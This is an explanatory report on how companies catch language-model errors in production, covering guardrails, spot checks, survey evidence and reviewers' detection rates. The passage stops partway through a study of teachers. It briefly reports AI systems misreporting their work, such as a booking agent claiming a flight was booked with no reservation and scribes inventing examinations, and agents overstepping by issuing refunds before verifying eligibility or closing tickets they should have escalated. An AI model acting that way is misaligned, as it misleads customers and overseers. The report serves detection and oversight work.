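# How businesses catch model errors in production

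## What counts as a model error in production, and how is catching it measured?

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly adding a likely continuation. Companies use these models to answer customers' questions, draft documents, write software and summarise medical records. A system is in production once real customers or employees are using it. The company has usually tested it by then, but some of its output will still be wrong. A model error is an output or action of a model in production that is false, incomplete, unsupported or wrong for the task.

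Conventional software often crashes or returns an error message when something goes wrong, but a language model that gets a refund policy wrong writes just as fluently as when it gets the policy right. LangChain, which sells tools for testing and monitoring these systems, notes in its guide *LLM Evals* (2026) that the code can run cleanly and pass its functional tests while the answer is wrong. A person or another program therefore has to check the content.

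### The parts of a deployed system

The model is only one part of what a customer deals with. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes the support assistants at Nubank, a digital bank with more than 100 million users. One of them answers questions about cards that have not arrived. Its model receives written instructions on its role, tone and legal limits, and a step-by-step routine that the bank adapted from its procedures for human staff. It can call three tools (functions in the bank's software): one fetches the customer's profile, one looks up the delivery and one orders a replacement card. A scratchpad records what the customer has said and which step comes next. The assistant transfers the conversation to a person if it cannot retrieve the data it needs, meets a case outside its routines or has low confidence in its reply.

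A system like this, in which a language model takes several steps and uses tools to complete a task, is called an agent. Simpler assistants only answer questions, often by retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system fetches documents, such as help-centre pages, and the model answers from them. With either kind, the company can keep a trace, which is a stored record of a request with its prompts, retrieved documents, tool calls and output. Without a trace, an engineer who hears about a bad answer a week later has little information for working out what went wrong.

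Such a system may give different answers to the same question. Much of this variation is deliberate, because the model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text and the system draws one at random. Engineers can switch the randomness off by setting the "temperature" to zero, so the system always takes the most probable piece, yet outputs still vary in practice. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering article from an AI company, traces the remaining variation to the server. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes with the load. Batch size can affect the order in which the hardware adds long lists of numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different total, which occasionally leads the system to choose a different word.

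Variation between replies makes errors harder to pin down, though it is not an error in itself, since two differently worded replies can both be right. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that succeeds at a task 75% of the time, and so has only about a 42% chance (0.75³) of succeeding three times in a row. A team therefore learns fairly little from getting one good answer before release, and may find nothing wrong when it re-runs a question after a complaint.

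### Six kinds of error

The best-known kind of error is what engineers call a hallucination, in which a model states as fact something that is false or has no support in its sources. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a full-fare ticket and then claim the discount within 90 days. The airline had no such rule, according to the trade news outlet PYMNTS in *Courts to Companies* (2026).

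A model can also be given the right material and misuse it. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, discuss AI scribes, which draft clinical notes from medical consultations. Two of the three commercial products they audited turned patients' histories from telephone consultations into physical examinations that nobody had performed. An assistant can also be faithful to its source and still be wrong because the source is out of date, for example when it accurately quotes last year's returns policy to a customer.

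Omissions are harder to spot because there is no wrong sentence to find. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation in which clinicians checked 147 AI-written summaries of patient charts and flagged 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations. In the scribe audit by Fox and colleagues, the largest group of failures was allergy and medication information that was missing from the note or recorded wrongly.

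An agent can take the wrong action even when its reply reads well. Anthropic gives the example of a booking agent that tells the customer "Your flight has been booked" when the database may hold no reservation. An agent can also act in the wrong order. LangChain's list of failures includes an agent that called the refund tool before verifying that the customer was eligible.

An agent makes an error when it keeps a request that should go to a person, even if everything it writes is true. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), a stress test of agents, found that support agents sometimes closed tickets they should have escalated. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) frames the decision as a comparison between the cost of a wrong action (c_w) and the cost of a person's time (c_l). If the agent is right with probability p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_w. Assuming the person gets it right, handing over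 is cheaper whenever p is below 1 − c_l/c_w. If a mistake costs $50 and a handover $5, the agent should hand over anything it is less than 90% sure of. The rule depends on the agent estimating p accurately, because an overconfident agent will act on cases it should hand over and an underconfident one will hand over work it could have done.

The last kind of error starts outside the model. In March 2026 Anthropic released a change to Claude Code, its coding agent, that was meant to clear old reasoning once from any session left idle for more than an hour. A bug made it clear reasoning again on every later turn, so the agent became forgetful and repetitive although the model had not changed. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and use by the company's staff. Anthropic says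 users' reports led it to the problem.

These kinds of error overlap, and a single error can be both a software fault and an invented fact. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal assistant system, used by one person rather than a business, in which a logging bug saved a web error page into the material the model was due to summarise. The model turned the error text into a confident industry analysis about a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) divides failures more finely, into fifteen kinds, including wrong tool calls and drift between versions.

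A company's measured error rate also depends on what it counts as an error. Fox and colleagues report at least one verified failure in 31.3% of 565 notes from the three scribes. Excluding invented identity details and dates, which a patient record would have filled in beforehand, lowers the share to 24.8%.

### Four chances to catch an error

The first chance to catch the Air Canada error came before release. In an offline evaluation, a team runs the system on a fixed set of cases, often with known good answers, before a version goes live. A test question about bereavement fares might have exposed the invented rule, but someone would have had to think of it. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that controlled tests cannot account for the variety of real use.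 With gradual release, some testing continues in live use. Nubank gives a new version 1–5% of its traffic at first and watches satisfaction, escalations and errors before expanding it.

A second chance to catch an error comes between generation and delivery. A guardrail is an automatic check that can block, change or escalate an output before the user sees it. It may be a simple rule about forbidden words or formats, or a grounding check, which tests whether the supplied documents support the claims in the output. A grounding check against the airline's real policy might have stopped the sentence about claiming afterwards. Human approval, in which a person reviews the output before anyone sends it or acts on it, is slower, so it suits a drafted letter better than a live chat. It is also vulnerable to automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

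After Moffatt got his answer, the airline could still have found the error in its records. People can find such errors through a spot check, which means reviewing a sample of outputs, usually after delivery. A model grader, a language model that scores another model's output against written criteria, can also find them (researchers also call this "LLM-as-a-judge"). Scoring real outputs while the system is in use is called online evaluation. If the airline had found the error at this stage, it could have corrected the answer for Moffatt and fixed the problem for everyone who asked later.

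Otherwise, a business discovers the error after it has caused harm. Air Canada refused Moffatt's claim, he took the dispute to a tribunal in British Columbia, and in February 2024 the tribunal held the airline liable for what its chatbot had told him.

### Stopping an error, and estimating how many there are

A guardrail is meant to stop one particular bad answer. hamel.dev's *What's the difference between guardrails & evaluators?*, part of an online guide to testing AI systems, describes guardrails as fast, simple checks that typically have a few milliseconds to run. Teams treat a guardrail's false alarm as a product bug, because a user sees the system block a good answer. The guide calls checks that run afterwards, and can take longer, evaluators. They measure qualities such as correctness and completeness, and leave the original answer in place.

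Suppose a support assistant gives 10,000 answers a day, of which 200 are wrong, and reviewers read 400 answers picked at random and judge every one correctly. They should expect to find about 8 errors. This is a very poor way to stop errors, because the other 192 go unnoticed and the 8 have already reached customers. But it gives a decent estimate of the error rate, since 8 in 400 is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 4%.

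### Recall, false alarms and precision

Now suppose that the company runs an automatic check on all 10,000 answers. The check's recall is the share of actual errors that it flags. Its false-alarm rate is the share of correct answers that it wrongly flags. With a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the day looks like this:

| | Wrong answers | Correct answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 490 | 650 |
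| Not flagged | 40 | 9,310 | 9,350 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged answers that are actually wrong, here 160 out of 650, or about a quarter. It is this low because correct answers outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so the 5% of correct answers that the check flags outnumber the 80% of wrong answers that it catches. If the assistant gave 2,000 wrong answers a day instead of 200, the same check would catch 1,600 of them and raise 400 false alarms, and its precision would be 80%.

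Precision measured in one setting may therefore not hold in another. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports precision and recall above 90% for handovers by a triage agent, which questions customers and routes them to the right team. If cases that need a person are rarer among live customers than among the test cases, precision will be lower in production, even if the agent behaves identically.

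If the system blocks all 650 flagged answers a day, 490 customers lose a correct reply. If staff instead spend two minutes reading each one, the work takes almost 22 hours a day, close to three full-time jobs. Making the check less sensitive reduces false alarms but lets more errors through.

### Why recall is hard to know

A company that reads all 650 flagged answers learns the check's precision but not its recall, which also depends on the 40 errors among the 9,350 answers nobody read. The table above is easy to fill in only because the example assumes that 200 answers were wrong. In production, nobody has the correct answers to questions customers have just asked. Rao and colleagues quote other researchers' observation that correct labels after deployment are often "delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". Reading a random sample of the unflagged answers helps, but slowly, because 500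 of them would contain only about two errors.

Lin and colleagues built a tool that looks for omissions in AI-written summaries of hospital stays. Two clinicians reviewed its ten highest-ranked suspected omissions for each of 25 stays. At least one of them confirmed 5.6 of the ten on average, compared with 3.3 for a method that relied on a language model to judge importance. The review measured how many of these flags were correct, but not what share of all omissions the tool found (its recall), because the clinicians didn't compile a full list of what each summary lacked.

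Complaints are a weak substitute for such a list. A participant in a workshop for the report by Rao and colleagues warned that people tend to ignore automatic feedback requests unless they are unhappy, and a customer who believes a wrong answer has no reason to be unhappy yet. Researchers can also plant known errors in test outputs and count how many a check finds, which gives its recall on planted errors. But when Fox and colleagues built a benchmark of 500 clinical notes with one planted error each, they found that no flagging threshold set on the benchmark carried over to real notes from commercial scribes.

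Expert-written answers are sometimes unreliable as an answer key. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with transcripts of the same consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the averages were 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Their standard is strict, since it counts omissions that a good short note can properly make. Even so, anyone who uses those notes as the answer key will sometimes count a check's correct flag as a false alarm.

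## What checks do companies say they run?

Companies rarely publish the error rates of their AI systems, let alone the share of errors their checks catch. Most of what is publicly known about their checks comes from surveys and interviews. Developers say they rely mainly on human judgment, and in two of three studies about half also use models to grade outputs. Nearly all respondents with agents in production keep some record of what the agent does, but fewer than half score its outputs while it is in use. None of the surveys measured how many errors these checks catch.

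### Who answered

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews with 20 teams whose agents served real users, 14 in full production and 6 in pilots. It also reports on an online survey that ran from July to October 2025 and drew 306 responses. The main survey figures come from the 86 responses about systems in production or pilot. The researchers found respondents through industry events, an online course at the University of California, Berkeley, and professional networks.

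Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) examined daily work more closely in a smaller study, *Results-Actionability Gap*. Between February and May 2025, they interviewed 19 people who mostly build products on other companies' models. The interviewees were researchers, designers, engineers, data scientists and marketers at organisations with fewer than five to more than 500 staff. Their products included a speech system for clinics, a legal research tool and an assistant for municipal services.

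The largest of the three is LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* (2026), a public survey that ran for two weeks from 18 November 2025 and received 1,340 responses. Of the respondents, 57% had agents in production. Because 63% worked in technology and 49% worked for companies with fewer than 100 people, the results are weak evidence about hospitals or insurers. LangChain also sells testing and monitoring tools, so the people who answer its surveys are probably more likely than most to use such tools.

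The shares below probably overstate how much checking the average company does. Everyone in these studies volunteered, and a company that never checked its chatbot after launch would have had little reason to take part. Pan and colleagues also say they document the leading edge of practice. The data in all three studies are from 2025, and practice may have changed since.

### Human review is the most common answer

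In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 23 of the 31 respondents with deployed agents who answered the question (74%) said they used human evaluation. The question was in an optional second part of the questionnaire. Even if those 31 were a random sample of teams with deployed agents, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 57% to 86%.

The conference abstract of *Measuring Agents in Production* states that 74% "depend primarily on human evaluation". The survey question doesn't support the word "primarily", because respondents were asked to tick every method that gave them confidence in their system's output, not to say which one mattered most. A team with ten automatic checks and an occasional expert review would count towards the 74%.

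The human category was also broad, covering expert review, manual citation checks, ratings from a crowd of reviewers, and red teaming, in which people try to expose weaknesses with misleading or hostile prompts. Teams often do red teaming before release. The 74% therefore does not measure the share of companies in which a person sees an answer before the customer does.

The interviews give a better idea of what people do. One team uses human approval in the strict sense, with an agent that recommends fixes when an online service has a problem and engineers who decide whether to carry them out. Two other teams, one working on insurance claims and one on cloud engineering, have a model grader score its confidence in each response, then send experts the low-confidence responses and a random sample of the high-confidence ones. Another team uses no automated methods and adjusts its agent by hand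 for each client in response to feedback.

In LangChain's survey, 59.8% report using human review. The wording suggests that this is a share of the organisations that run evaluations, and 29.5% of respondents run none. If so, only about 42% of all respondents use human review.

Much human checking is informal. Twelve of the 19 people whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed described "vibe checks", in which someone tries out the product and judges whether the output seems right. One participant called these checks "irreplaceable". They can be fairly methodical. The designer of a creative-writing assistant ran similar prompts for different fictional characters, asked whether each reply sounded like that character, and entered a mark in a large spreadsheet. Another participant used informal trials to decide what to look for, then generated a larger batch of responses with different models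 and settings for users to rate. This checking mostly happens during development, so it can improve a product before launch but doesn't catch wrong answers that customers get later.

Fifteen of the 19 used expert review. In one case lawyers checked legal accuracy, and in another interior designers scored the outputs of a retail product. Seventeen collected feedback from users, often through a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Six participants doubted that such simple signals were very useful. The participant working on legal research explained that an answer can go wrong in several specific ways, and a thumbs-down does not show which. Another team had added a menu of likely reasons for dissatisfaction.

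At a company that makes voice assistants for cars, researchers asked people to think aloud as they used the product. The assistant sometimes did something only roughly related to the request. The engineers watching saw a bug, but the user was delighted and believed the assistant had done what they wanted, so they would presumably have pressed thumbs-up despite the error.

Earlier studies also found that teams relied on people to check model output. Van der Maden and colleagues summarise a study at Microsoft by Nahar and colleagues, which drew on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses. According to their summary, teams spent 76.6% of their effort on manual testing, only 36.3% had proper evaluation mechanisms, and 46.5% chose their measures ad hoc. An older study of people working on text generation, from before the boom in language models, found that 71% trusted manual inspection over automated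 measures. None of these studies tested how many errors reviewers find.

### Model graders and rules

Estimates of how many teams use model graders vary far more than estimates of human review:

| Study | When | People | Model graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| van der Maden and colleagues | February to May 2025 | 15 of 19 (expert review) | 3 of 19 |
| Pan and colleagues | July to October 2025 | 74% (23 of 31) | 52% (16 of 31) |
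| LangChain | November to December 2025 | 59.8% | 53.3% |

Graders may have become more common during 2025, which would fit the order of the studies' dates. The interviews also included designers and marketers, whereas the two surveys were aimed at people building agents, who are more likely to have set up automated grading. Finally, survey respondents may tick a method on a list that they wouldn't have thought to mention in an interview.

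Pan and colleagues use both "model-based evaluation" and "LLM-as-a-judge" for the same 52%, but their questionnaire listed LLM-as-a-judge as one of six options in a model-based group. Two other options were asking the model the same question several times to see whether the answers agree, and estimating confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to its own words. A team could use either without having a second model grade outputs against written criteria, so the share using a model grader in this strict sense may be lower than 52%.

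Of the three interviewees who used graders, one used them to check whether the retrieved documents supported a chatbot's answers, and another to score outputs for truthfulness and completeness. A fourth participant rejected graders as a "black box" whose judgments nobody could trace. The surveys do not show how often the graders were right.

Few teams rely on a grader alone. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 39% of respondents combined model-based and human checks, or 12 of the 16 who used model-based ones. Every interviewed team with a grader also had people reviewing outputs. Human review adds less protection if people see only the outputs the grader flags, because they won't see the errors it misses. The random samples taken by the insurance and cloud teams are useful because they can include those errors.

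Rule-based checks came third in that survey, used by 13 people (42%). Model-based checks had only three more users, so the order could easily change in another sample. The rules covered grammar, syntax and requirements specific to fields such as medicine or finance. Pan and colleagues suggest that rules are less common because support, personnel and compliance work call for judgments that go beyond checking format. Coding agents are an exception, because developers can check the code by compiling it and running tests.

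Older automated measures such as BLEU and ROUGE, which compare an output's wording with that of a reference text, have mostly dropped out of use for this kind of work. LangChain found limited adoption, and suggests that they fit poorly when several different replies would be valid. For example, a support assistant can correctly explain how to return a pair of shoes in words that hardly overlap with the reference, or copy the reference almost exactly but give the wrong number of days for returns.

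### Tests before release, and records afterwards

Fifteen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no benchmark (a curated set of tasks with expected outputs). Those teams relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which give different users different versions of a system and compare the results. These methods can show that one version works better than another, but a team that relies on them learns about many of its errors from the users who received them.

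The teams without a benchmark had practical reasons. In regulated fields, teams found no suitable public data, and two spent months collecting and labelling their own. A company that automates communications customised its agent for each client, with different tools and local forms of speech, so no single test set would have suited every client. One of the five teams with a benchmark built it from scratch with experts' labels, and the other four assembled theirs from material they already had, such as logs, support tickets and test cases.

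Testing before release is more common among LangChain's respondents, 52.4% of whom run offline evaluations on test sets. The difference from 5 teams in 20 may be due to chance or to differences between the two samples, but a "test set" is also an easier standard to meet. A small company that tries the same 20 prompts after each change could reasonably say it has one, even if nobody has written down the right answers.

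Fewer teams evaluate outputs once a system is live. In LangChain's survey, 37.3% of all respondents run online evaluations, as do 44.8% of those with agents in production. Of the production group, 22.8% run neither offline nor online evaluations. Some of them may still check their agents' work, because a firm whose staff read and approve every draft may not count that as evaluation.

Record-keeping is much more common. LangChain found that 89% of respondents have some form of observability (tools for seeing what a system did), and 62% can inspect an agent's individual steps and tool calls. Among respondents with agents in production, the shares rise to 94% and 71.5%. Only 44.8% of that group run online evaluations, so at least 49% can see what their agents do but do not systematically score it.

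An error in a trace goes unnoticed until a person or program checks the trace. Observability alone therefore mainly helps teams more quickly diagnose errors they already know about.

Monte Carlo's *Agents in Production* (2026), a survey of 260 practitioners at organisations with at least 1,000 employees, also reports that companies have deployed agents faster than they have developed the means to run them. Monte Carlo and LangChain both sell products meant to close this gap, so they have an interest in reporting it, which is a reason to interpret the findings with care. LangChain's figures are not especially convenient for it, however, because 94% already had some tracing software, which might leave fewer new customers.

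### Limiting what an agent can do

Some teams reduce the need for checks by restricting the agent. Six of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed gave their agents read-only access to data, so a mistaken diagnosis produces a bad report but doesn't change the live system. Three ran their agents in a sandbox, an isolated copy where the agent can make changes without affecting real users. One of these agents moves old code to a new version of its software, and the team merges the result only after it passes automated tests.

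Interviewed teams said they often launched agents internally first, because errors do less damage there and colleagues can oversee the agent. In the survey, employees were the main users of 52% of deployed agents. Slower responses also leave time for a person to read the output, and 66% of respondents could accept a response time of minutes or longer. In 7 of the 20 case studies, human review was part of a process with no pressing deadline. Live support chats don't leave time for this kind of review, and customer service was the most common main use among LangChain's respondents, at 26.5%.

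Pan and colleagues also report that 68% of deployed agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes. The survey asked how many steps the agent could take before it needed input from its user, so an intervention doesn't have to involve supervision. An assistant that looks up an account, finds two orders and asks the customer which one she means would count, even though nobody has checked its work.

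### What executives report

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2025* (2025) reports a survey of 1,993 people at all levels of organisations in 105 countries, carried out in June and July 2025. It covers AI of all kinds, not only language models. Among respondents whose organisations used AI, 51% said it had caused at least one negative consequence in the past year. Inaccuracy was the most common cause, at 30%, and 54% said their organisations were working to reduce the risk of inaccuracy.

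In the same survey, 65% of "high performers" said their organisation had defined how and when model outputs need human validation, compared with 23% of other respondents. McKinsey's high performers are the roughly 6% of respondents who credit AI with a significant share of their organisation's profits. Across both groups, about a quarter reported a defined process. That is far below the 74% of agent builders who reported human evaluation, but McKinsey's question is stricter, because staff may well check outputs at a company that has not defined which ones need checking.

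The association between human validation and profits is weak evidence that validation works. High performers were also more likely to redesign their workflows, have committed leaders and spend more on AI, and any of these could explain their results. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), based on the following year's survey of 1,719 people, again lists human validation among the practices that high performers are more likely to follow. It reports which risks companies are trying to reduce, but gives no new figure for negative consequences.

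A second McKinsey survey, *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), covered about 500 organisations between December 2025 and January 2026. Only about 8% reported AI-related incidents, about the same share as the year before, although 74% called inaccuracy a highly relevant risk. The 8% appears to contradict the earlier survey, where the figure was 51% overall and 30% for inaccuracy alone.

Wording probably explains much of the gap. Suppose a support assistant promises a customer a $40 refund that the company does not offer, and a manager pays it to avoid an argument. The manager would say yes if asked whether AI inaccuracy had ever had a negative consequence. But many organisations use "incident" for events serious enough to go through a formal reporting process, and this refund would not qualify. McKinsey's article on the trust survey does not define "incident".

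The two surveys also asked different people. The 2025 respondents worked at all levels and in many functions, whereas the trust survey went to people with responsibility for or expertise in AI governance, risk or investment. These people may know more about serious failures, but they are less likely to hear about a problem like the refund because they depend on other staff to report it.

Neither figure includes errors that nobody in the company noticed, so a low number could reflect reliable systems or poor detection. In McKinsey's survey, high performers report more negative consequences than other organisations, even though they are more likely to have defined rules for human validation. They may be better at finding errors, but they also have about twice as many AI uses in operation, and so more opportunities for error. The survey results cannot separate these two effects.

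Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), part of the university's annual AI Index, reports that the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. This rise is compatible with a steady 8% of organisations reporting incidents, because the database counts events, not organisations, and depends on what becomes public. The count would rise if more companies used AI, if each affected company had more incidents, or if the press paid more attention. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often deployed models make errors.

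### What a "yes" is worth

A survey answer shows that a check exists somewhere in a company, but not how much of the output it covers. Suppose two companies both tick "human review", and each uses the support assistant from the earlier example, which gives 10,000 answers a day, 200 of them wrong. At one company, an employee reads 100 random answers each day, so she can catch only about 1% of the errors. At the other, staff approve every answer before it goes out, so they could stop every error, though they may miss many.

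Companies can also answer "yes" to using automated checks if a grader scores every output and sends the worst to an expert, or if someone ran a grader on a test set last spring. The surveys don't show whether anyone acts on the results. Van der Maden and colleagues found teams that collected evaluation data but could not tell whether the prompt, the retrieval step or the model had caused a failure.

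People also tend to describe their own practice favourably. The survey by Pan and colleagues made candour easier by letting respondents answer that they were not yet confident in their system's quality. But the question was optional, and someone with little to report could stop the survey before reaching it.

The practitioner studies also leave a gap, because they ask about products and agents that a team has built, while the AI tools that companies have rolled out most widely are chatbots. Tinkoff and colleagues report that 47% of respondents' organisations are scaling chatbots across the business, compared with about 20% for agents. When an employee asks a general chatbot to summarise a contract, she may be the only person who checks the summary, and there is no product team to answer a survey about it.

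Watching people work can reveal things that a questionnaire would miss. For *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) followed a university team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. A researcher joined the team and observed it for about 71 hours. The team combined experts' opinions, developers' judgment and a model grader, so it would have looked thorough in any of the surveys. But the experts tired of the repetitive tasks and struggled to write evaluation criteria. The chatbot had not yet been released, and nobody seems to have done a similar study inside a company with a live system. Until someone does, surveys could ask how many outputs staff read last week, how they chose them and how many errors they found.

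## How many errors do human reviewers catch?

In experiments, human reviewers caught from about a third of errors to more than 90% of them. Much of the difference comes from the type of error. People usually notice a garbled word or a number with its digits swapped, but they often miss a fluent answer that breaks a rule or leaves out a warning.

The number of errors a company catches also depends on how much of the output reviewers read. Human approval puts every error in front of a reviewer, but at 30 seconds an answer, approving all 10,000 daily answers of the support assistant in the earlier example would take about 83 hours a day. A spot check takes far less time, but reviewers never see most of the errors.

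### What a sample can show

The sample is more useful for finding out whether a problem exists. If a share p of outputs is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen outputs are all right is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 100 answers and an error rate of 2%, that chance is 87%. On the other 13% of days, the reviewer finds nothing wrong, although the assistant has made its usual 200 errors.

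Rare errors need much larger samples:

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Outputs to read for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

To have about a 95% chance of including at least one error, a random sample needs roughly 3 divided by the error rate outputs. If a reviewer reads 300 random outputs and finds no errors, the true rate is therefore probably below 3 in 300, or 1%. That rate may be acceptable for a tool that suggests email subject lines, but not for one that answers questions about drug doses.

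Spot checks work best on faults that recur. Suppose an outdated help page leads the assistant to give 20 customers a day the wrong deadline for returns. A daily sample of 100 answers has an 18% chance of including one of these on a given day and a 75% chance over a week. By then about 140 customers will have received the wrong deadline, but the team can correct the page so that later customers get the right one. If the assistant makes a one-off mistake, the sample has a 1% chance of including it, and finding it doesn't prevent any other errors. A team can catch more of the serious errors by sampling more heavily from risky topics such as refunds, as long as it adjusts for the uneven sampling when it estimates the overall error rate.

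All these figures assume the reviewer recognises every error she reads. If she recognises only a third of them, an error rate of 1% will look like 0.33%, and she will need to read about 900 outputs instead of 299 for a 95% chance of noticing an error.

### Doctors approving drafted replies

Biro and colleagues (2025) found that primary care physicians caught roughly one third of the errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. They tested 20 physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore-Washington area. Each physician read 18 messages from fictitious patients and edited the AI's draft replies before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained serious errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them: a misspelt medicine name, outdated advice on Covid-19 vaccines, a reply that overlooked signs of a possible blood clot, and one that mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis,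 a dangerous complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

Twenty physicians missed, on average, two thirds of the AI-generated drafts that contained errors, according to *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, PcMED Project's summary for clinicians. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and only one addressed all four errors. Afterwards, 90% said the drafts were trustworthy and 75% said they were safe to use.

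Depending on the draft, 35% to 45% of the physicians sent it unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, many must have edited the draft without fixing the error. They improved the tone or added a sentence, but the reply was still dangerous, so a clinic that treats edits as proof of careful review would be misled.

The exact rate is uncertain because the study included 20 physicians and four errors, and a different set of errors might have given quite a different result. Every physician worked from drafts, so the study doesn't show how many would have overlooked the ketoacidosis if they had written the reply themselves.

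### Which errors people notice

A much larger experiment compared several types of error. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to decide whether figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions were correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves so that they could control the errors. Each screen showed a table, a suggested figure for a particular year and category of emissions, and the rules for what counted as a valid figure.

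Participants caught 82% of misspelt values, such as those with confused digits, and about 77% of values that came from the wrong cell of the table. They caught only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the rules to recognise. One suggestion was correct but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know that there are two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly. Each of these rates comes from a handful of tables at most, so the gap between easy and hard errors is more reliable than the exact percentages.

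Overall, participants judged about two thirds of the suggestions correctly. Four of the seven scored tables had a wrong suggestion, so a person who rejected every suggestion without looking would have scored 57%.

Anyone can spot a mistyped value by comparing two numbers, but to spot a broken rule, a reviewer has to know the rule and think of applying it. Likewise, in customer support, a reviewer who doesn't know an airline's policy on bereavement fares would have no reason to question a clear, polite sentence that misstates it.

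Omissions are even harder to catch, because they leave no wrong sentence to find. *For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI scribes, reports invented content in 1.47% of note sentences and omissions in 3.45% of transcript sentences. Of the inventions, 44% were serious enough to change a patient's diagnosis or treatment, as were 16.7% of the omissions, or about 0.65% of note sentences and 0.58% of transcript sentences. Since a transcript is normally much longer than the note, serious omissions may well outnumber serious inventions.

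The ketoacidosis draft in the study by Biro and colleagues had an error of this kind. Its general advice about stomach viruses was mostly accurate, but it didn't mention the possibility of ketoacidosis. Only 5 of the 20 physicians flagged the error.

### Where review works well

The best evidence comes from a study of dictated medical notes, *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018). It followed 217 notes that doctors dictated at two US health organisations in 2016, before hospitals used large language models. Speech-recognition software turned each recording into text, a professional transcriptionist edited it, and the doctor then reviewed and signed it. The researchers compared every version with a transcript they had made by listening to the recording repeatedly.

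Before anyone edited the notes, 63.6% had at least one error that could affect the patient's care, billing or a legal case. The share fell to 14.7% after transcriptionists edited them and to 7.8% after doctors did. The number of these errors fell from 468 to 41 and then to 21, so transcriptionists removed about 91% of them and doctors removed about half of the rest.

The transcriptionists had several advantages. Editing was their job, and they could normally compare the text with the recording. The software made more than 7 errors per 100 words, so they had good reason to expect mistakes. Many of the mistakes were also obvious nonsense, such as "cereal" for "serial". Language models make fewer such errors, and the errors they do make read more fluently. The doctors were approving text that was already mostly right, which is closer to what companies ask of people who approve a model's drafts.

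O'Kane and colleagues cite the fall from 63.6% to 7.8% as evidence that human review makes a meaningful difference to AI-generated notes. But transcriptionists were responsible for most of that fall, and only the clinician checks the draft in the AI scribe process that the review describes.

Even people who are paid to look for errors miss some. Two of the researchers' annotators worked independently on a subset of 33 notes, and each missed about 22% of the errors the other found. Most of the errors that only one of them found were minor changes to ordinary English words.

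Some evidence on how well people review language model output is also encouraging. Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, had six emergency physicians in Seoul write discharge notes for 50 past cases in a simulated record system, first by hand and then by editing a model's drafts. An audit of the drafts found six omissions and one invented procedure, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed the invented procedure, and the least experienced physician left it in.

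This is a single error, so it is weak evidence of how often physicians catch invented details in general. The study's design probably helped them catch it. They had written their own notes on the same 50 cases and then taken only a one-hour break before seeing the drafts, so they may have remembered that the patient had no splint. In ordinary use, a physician would see the draft without having written a note first.

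The omissions are harder to interpret. Song and colleagues checked the physicians' handwritten notes for the missing items and found that 21 of 36 notes left out the same thing. They take this as a sign that the items were not critical to safety. It could also mean that physicians and the model tend to miss the same details, in which case a physician's approval would be a weak check on what the model leaves out.

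### Why reviewers accept wrong answers

Automation bias is one explanation for why reviewers miss errors. A reviewer who is given a finished answer only has to look for a reason to reject it instead of producing one herself, and accepting it is nearly always less work. The model's answer also gives her a starting point, and people tend to adjust too little from a starting point even when they can see that it is wrong.

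In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tried to separate the effect of a suggestion coming from AI from the effect of seeing any suggestion. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. They told some teachers that the grade came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI system. The grade was always wrong, because the work deserved 8 in one version and 2 in the other. A list on the screen showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so the teachers could work out the fair grade without expert judgment.

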